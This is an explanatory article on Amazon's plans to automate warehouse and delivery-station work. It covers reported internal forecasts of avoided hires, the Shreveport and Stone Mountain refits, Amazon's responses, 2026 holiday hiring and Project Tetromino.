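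Amazon's internal plans are forecasts too, but they are more informative than public promises because the company uses them to decide what to spend. *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots* reproduces at length an October 2025 New York Times article about a set of these plans. Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the US by 2027, which would save about 30 cents on each item that Amazon picks, packs and delivers. The team's ultimate goal was to automate 75% of operations.

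Executives also told Amazon's board that they hoped to keep the US workforce at about its current size while selling twice as many products by 2033. The figure of 600,000 avoided hires comes from this goal. Doubling sales over eight years with the same number of workers means cutting the labor needed per product by about 8% a year, which incremental improvement could plausibly achieve without a breakthrough.

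The plan for individual warehouses also looks incremental. Amazon's Shreveport warehouse employed a quarter fewer people in its first year than it would have without automation, and Amazon expected to need only half as many in 2026 as more robots arrived. People there barely touch an item once it is packaged, so the savings come largely from moving packages, which are easier for robots to handle than loose goods in a crowded bin. Amazon planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027.

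Some of these are existing warehouses, such as one in Stone Mountain, Georgia, that had about 4,000 workers. After the refit, Amazon's analysts expected it to handle 10% more items with as many as 1,200 fewer people, or up to 57% more items per worker. Amazon planned to reduce the workforce by not replacing people who leave. The whole program would cost less than $10 billion and save $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027, so it would pay for itself in that time even if robots could never pick every product.

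Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete, reflected the view of one group and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. It said that staffing numbers at Stone Mountain could change and that some refitted sites would employ more people. It also pointed out that it was about to hire 250,000 people for the 2025 holiday season.

A year later, Amazon announced that it would hire over 300,000 workers for the holiday season in full-time, part-time and seasonal jobs, 20% more than in 2025 (The Straits Times, *Amazon to hire over 300,000 workers for holiday season*, 2026). It was the first increase in three years, according to *Amazon to hire more than 300,000 US workers for holiday shopping rush* (Compton, 2026).

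This doesn't show that the plan has failed, because the 160,000 figure compares Amazon's future workforce with the one it would have needed without the robots. Amazon could meet the target and still hire a lot of people. According to the documents, Stone Mountain was expected to rely more on temporary workers after its refit. A better test is how many items Amazon handles per US employee (it had nearly 1.2 million in October 2025). If items per employee rise by about 9% a year, Amazon is on course to double its sales by 2033 without a larger workforce.

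Amazon's delivery stations, where packages are sorted for drivers, could be automated next. GeekWire describes them as mostly manual, with people often sorting parcels and loading them into bags by hand. In 2026 Business Insider reported on an internal document about Project Tetromino, a plan for "fully automated" stations that would process packages 2.5 times faster. Amazon could spend $103 million on a pilot site in 2028, then open five more in 2029 and ten in 2030. An Amazon spokesman said the details were inaccurate and did not reflect the company's current plans.

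Tetromino would also rely on redesigning the workplace. One technology Amazon is reportedly considering, from the startup Boxbot, uses conveyors and storage trays to put packages in loading order, so it does not need a robot that can handle anything. Even if Amazon kept to the reported schedule, it would have only 16 of these stations at the end of 2030, five years after the Times described its plan to automate most of its operations.
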